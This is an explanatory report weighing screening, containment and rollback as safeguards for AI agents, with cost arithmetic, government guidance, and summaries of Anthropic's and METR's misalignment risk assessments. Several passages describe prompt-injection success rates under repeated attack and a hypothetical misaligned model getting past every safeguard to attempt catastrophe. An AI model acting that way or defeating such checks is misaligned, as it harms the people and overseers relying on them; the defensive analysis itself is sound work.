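Cheaper network limits also change which combination is best. An internal copy of the package registry might cut their cost to $5,000, because builds would still work. With both backups and network limits in place, the expected loss would be $76,000. The better classifier would halve that loss, saving $38,000, but it would cost $40,000 in lost work, so it would no longer be worth buying.

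### Rare losses that an average hides

Suppose the $100,000 expected annual loss from leaks comes entirely from a 1-in-500 chance each year of a $50 million leak. The net gains in the original comparison would not change. But a company that can absorb a $100,000 loss every year might not survive a $50 million one, so it should be willing to pay more than $100,000 a year to avoid that risk.

The company would also struggle to notice the risk, because it would have a 99% chance of seeing no such leak in five years. If it relied on its own records, it would conclude that the network limits were worth nothing.

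Money cannot adequately compensate for some losses. Unlike a wrong charge, which a refund can settle, the disclosure of someone's medical history cannot be undone by a payment. The economists Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that people can value in a market, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory.

One way to handle such losses is to set a maximum acceptable chance and then choose the cheapest plan that meets it. If the company accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of the $50 million leak, it would have to take the data out of the agent's reach, regardless of how much that saves on average. Tighter network limits reduce the chance only to 1 in 2,500, and adding the better classifier reduces it only to 1 in 5,000, assuming the two fail independently.

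### Contain first or check first

Anthropic advises developers to design containment first and then steer the model's behavior. It bases this advice partly on the phished employee and the leak through Claude Cowork's approved connection, neither of which the model's own defenses could catch. Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

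Anthropic adds that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. When each missed action can do more damage, screening becomes more valuable too, so the second trend is a weaker argument for containment than it seems. A better argument is that a correctly set limit holds no matter how often someone tries to get past it. Limits can be set incorrectly, however, and Anthropic found out only months later that a configuration error had connected its test models to the internet.

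*Parallax* checks actions before they run and reserves rollback for harmful ones that the checks miss. Fixed rules settle most actions, and the harder ones go to classifiers and then a language model. Fokou tested the design by sending tool calls straight to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Across 280 test cases, the validator blocked 98.9% of attacks with no false alarms, and a stricter configuration blocked them all. Fokou built both the system and the tests, so the rate could be lower against an attacker who studies the rules.

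The two designs have much in common. The agent in *Parallax* cannot execute anything itself, which is a form of confinement, and Anthropic built auto mode for situations where a strong sandbox isn't available. They differ mainly in which safeguard a developer should build and trust first. For leaks, Anthropic's order is more convincing, because recovery can't undo a leak that screening misses. For messages the agent must be able to send, checks have to come first because a fixed limit would stop the work.

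Some designs combine the strategies in a single decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a system that judges an agent's plan before any step runs. Besides allowing or denying an action, the system can pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. Narrowing permissions uses screening to tighten confinement, so an agent with a suspicious plan loses some access but can continue its task. Tallam has measured only the core that makes these decisions, not whether the full system protects a working agent.

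A company can also reduce the number of harmful actions by choosing a better-behaved model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that extra spending on control, meaning security for AI agents, is likely to do more at present than extra spending on alignment. They point out that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Their argument supports both screening and containment but doesn't rank them, and it concerns what AI developers should do next. They accept that control will need continued investment to keep up with more capable agents.

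### Official guidance and human approval

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the main government advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. By that standard, the example company should not let its agent write freely to the production database.

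The agencies ask for both strategies:

- **Screening:** Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval before high-impact ones. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent.
- **Confinement:** Each agent should have the fewest permissions its task requires, and should run where it can't write to the logs.
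- **Recovery:** Organisations should be able to roll an agent back to a known good state, and should practise responding to a compromised one.

Until security practices mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asks for ways to interrupt or halt an agent. Neither document gives error rates or costs, so a company can use them as a checklist of safeguards but not to decide how much to spend on each one.

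For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but Kohli found that nine model judges were worth only about two independent ones. The agencies also list outgoing network connections among the actions a person should review. A coding agent may make hundreds of these a day, and reviewing them all would bring back approval fatigue.

Anthropic refers developers to a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. Whether an agent acts under its user's identity or its own matters for containment. An agent using its user's identity can do everything the user can, while one with its own identity can have fewer permissions, which an administrator can revoke separately. Anthropic expects the answer may be a blend of the two. The six agencies also recommend NIST's older "zero trust" guidance, under which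 a request gets no special trust for coming from inside a company's network.

Human approval is easiest to justify for irreversible actions, since nobody can correct them afterwards. The evidence against it comes mostly from routine prompts, where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Whether approval is worthwhile depends on how many requests people have to read and how many mistakes they catch.

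Suppose the example agent sends 2,000 messages and releases a year through approved channels. Reviewing each one takes three minutes, so reviewing them all takes 100 hours and costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. The expected loss from this kind of action is $40,000, so the reviewers have to prevent a quarter of it to cover their cost. If they prevented 13.6%, they would save only $5,440. But if 100 software releases account for half of the loss, reviewing only those releases costs $500, and the reviewers would cover that by preventing one-fortieth of the loss from releases. They are also more likely to read each request if they get two a week instead of 40.

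### Whether easy undo makes people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care when something protects them from the consequences. Chan and colleagues raised it as an objection to rollbacks for agents. In the economists' model described by the blog Healthcare Economist, effort lowers the chance of a loss but doesn't change its size. A sensible person adds effort until any more would be a greater burden than the loss it avoids. If backups make a deletion less harmful, that person stops adding effort sooner.

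Some loss of care is therefore reasonable. In the worked example, separate backups reduce the cost of a deletion from $20,000 to $2,000. At worst, developers would become so careless that all 40 proposed deletions ran, and the loss would be $80,000, half of what it was before.

If developers who trust the backups also stop checking where data goes, 1.3 extra leaks a year would wipe out the backups' net gain of $129,000. That would happen if the miss rate for leaks rose from 10% to about 23%. The objection is therefore most serious when people apply habits learned on reversible actions to irreversible ones. A harness can make that less likely by letting reversible edits through silently and making irreversible actions look different.

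A second problem arises when the person who takes less care doesn't bear the remaining loss. A developer may skip a review to save an hour, and customers may lose a day's orders as a result. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can encourage care if careful people pay less for it. A company could similarly charge each team for the restores it needs, although teams might then hide their mistakes.

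There is little direct evidence on how much easy undo reduces people's care when they work with agents. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on routine work without real users, so they could not measure whether staging makes people less careful. A company could find out by giving only some teams easy undo, planting harmless test mistakes in every team's work, and comparing how many each group catches.

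### When limited capability is the main protection

For preventing catastrophic harm, the limits of a model's capabilities may matter more than either strategy. In *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The rating had previously been "very low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats in its report. It judges its mitigations likely to prevent catastrophe if it knows about a model's misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and affects the model's behavior everywhere.

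In October, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

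The reason for a low rating matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a year, a 20% chance of getting past every safeguard, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being able to finish the attempt. The yearly risk is two in a million. If a later model could finish half the time, the risk would rise to one in a thousand with the same safeguards. To bring the risk back down to two in a million, the safeguards could fail only 0.04% of the time, 500 times less often than before. A more capable model would probably also be better at defeating them.

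Developers may get little warning, so one that waits for a clear sign of danger before strengthening its safeguards could be too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI speeds up its own development. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

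As models become more capable, fixed limits on the most dangerous actions matter more, and developers should test those limits against each new model before giving it more access. If they can't show that the limits hold, the remaining option is to withhold the access or the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged that the model could do too much damage.
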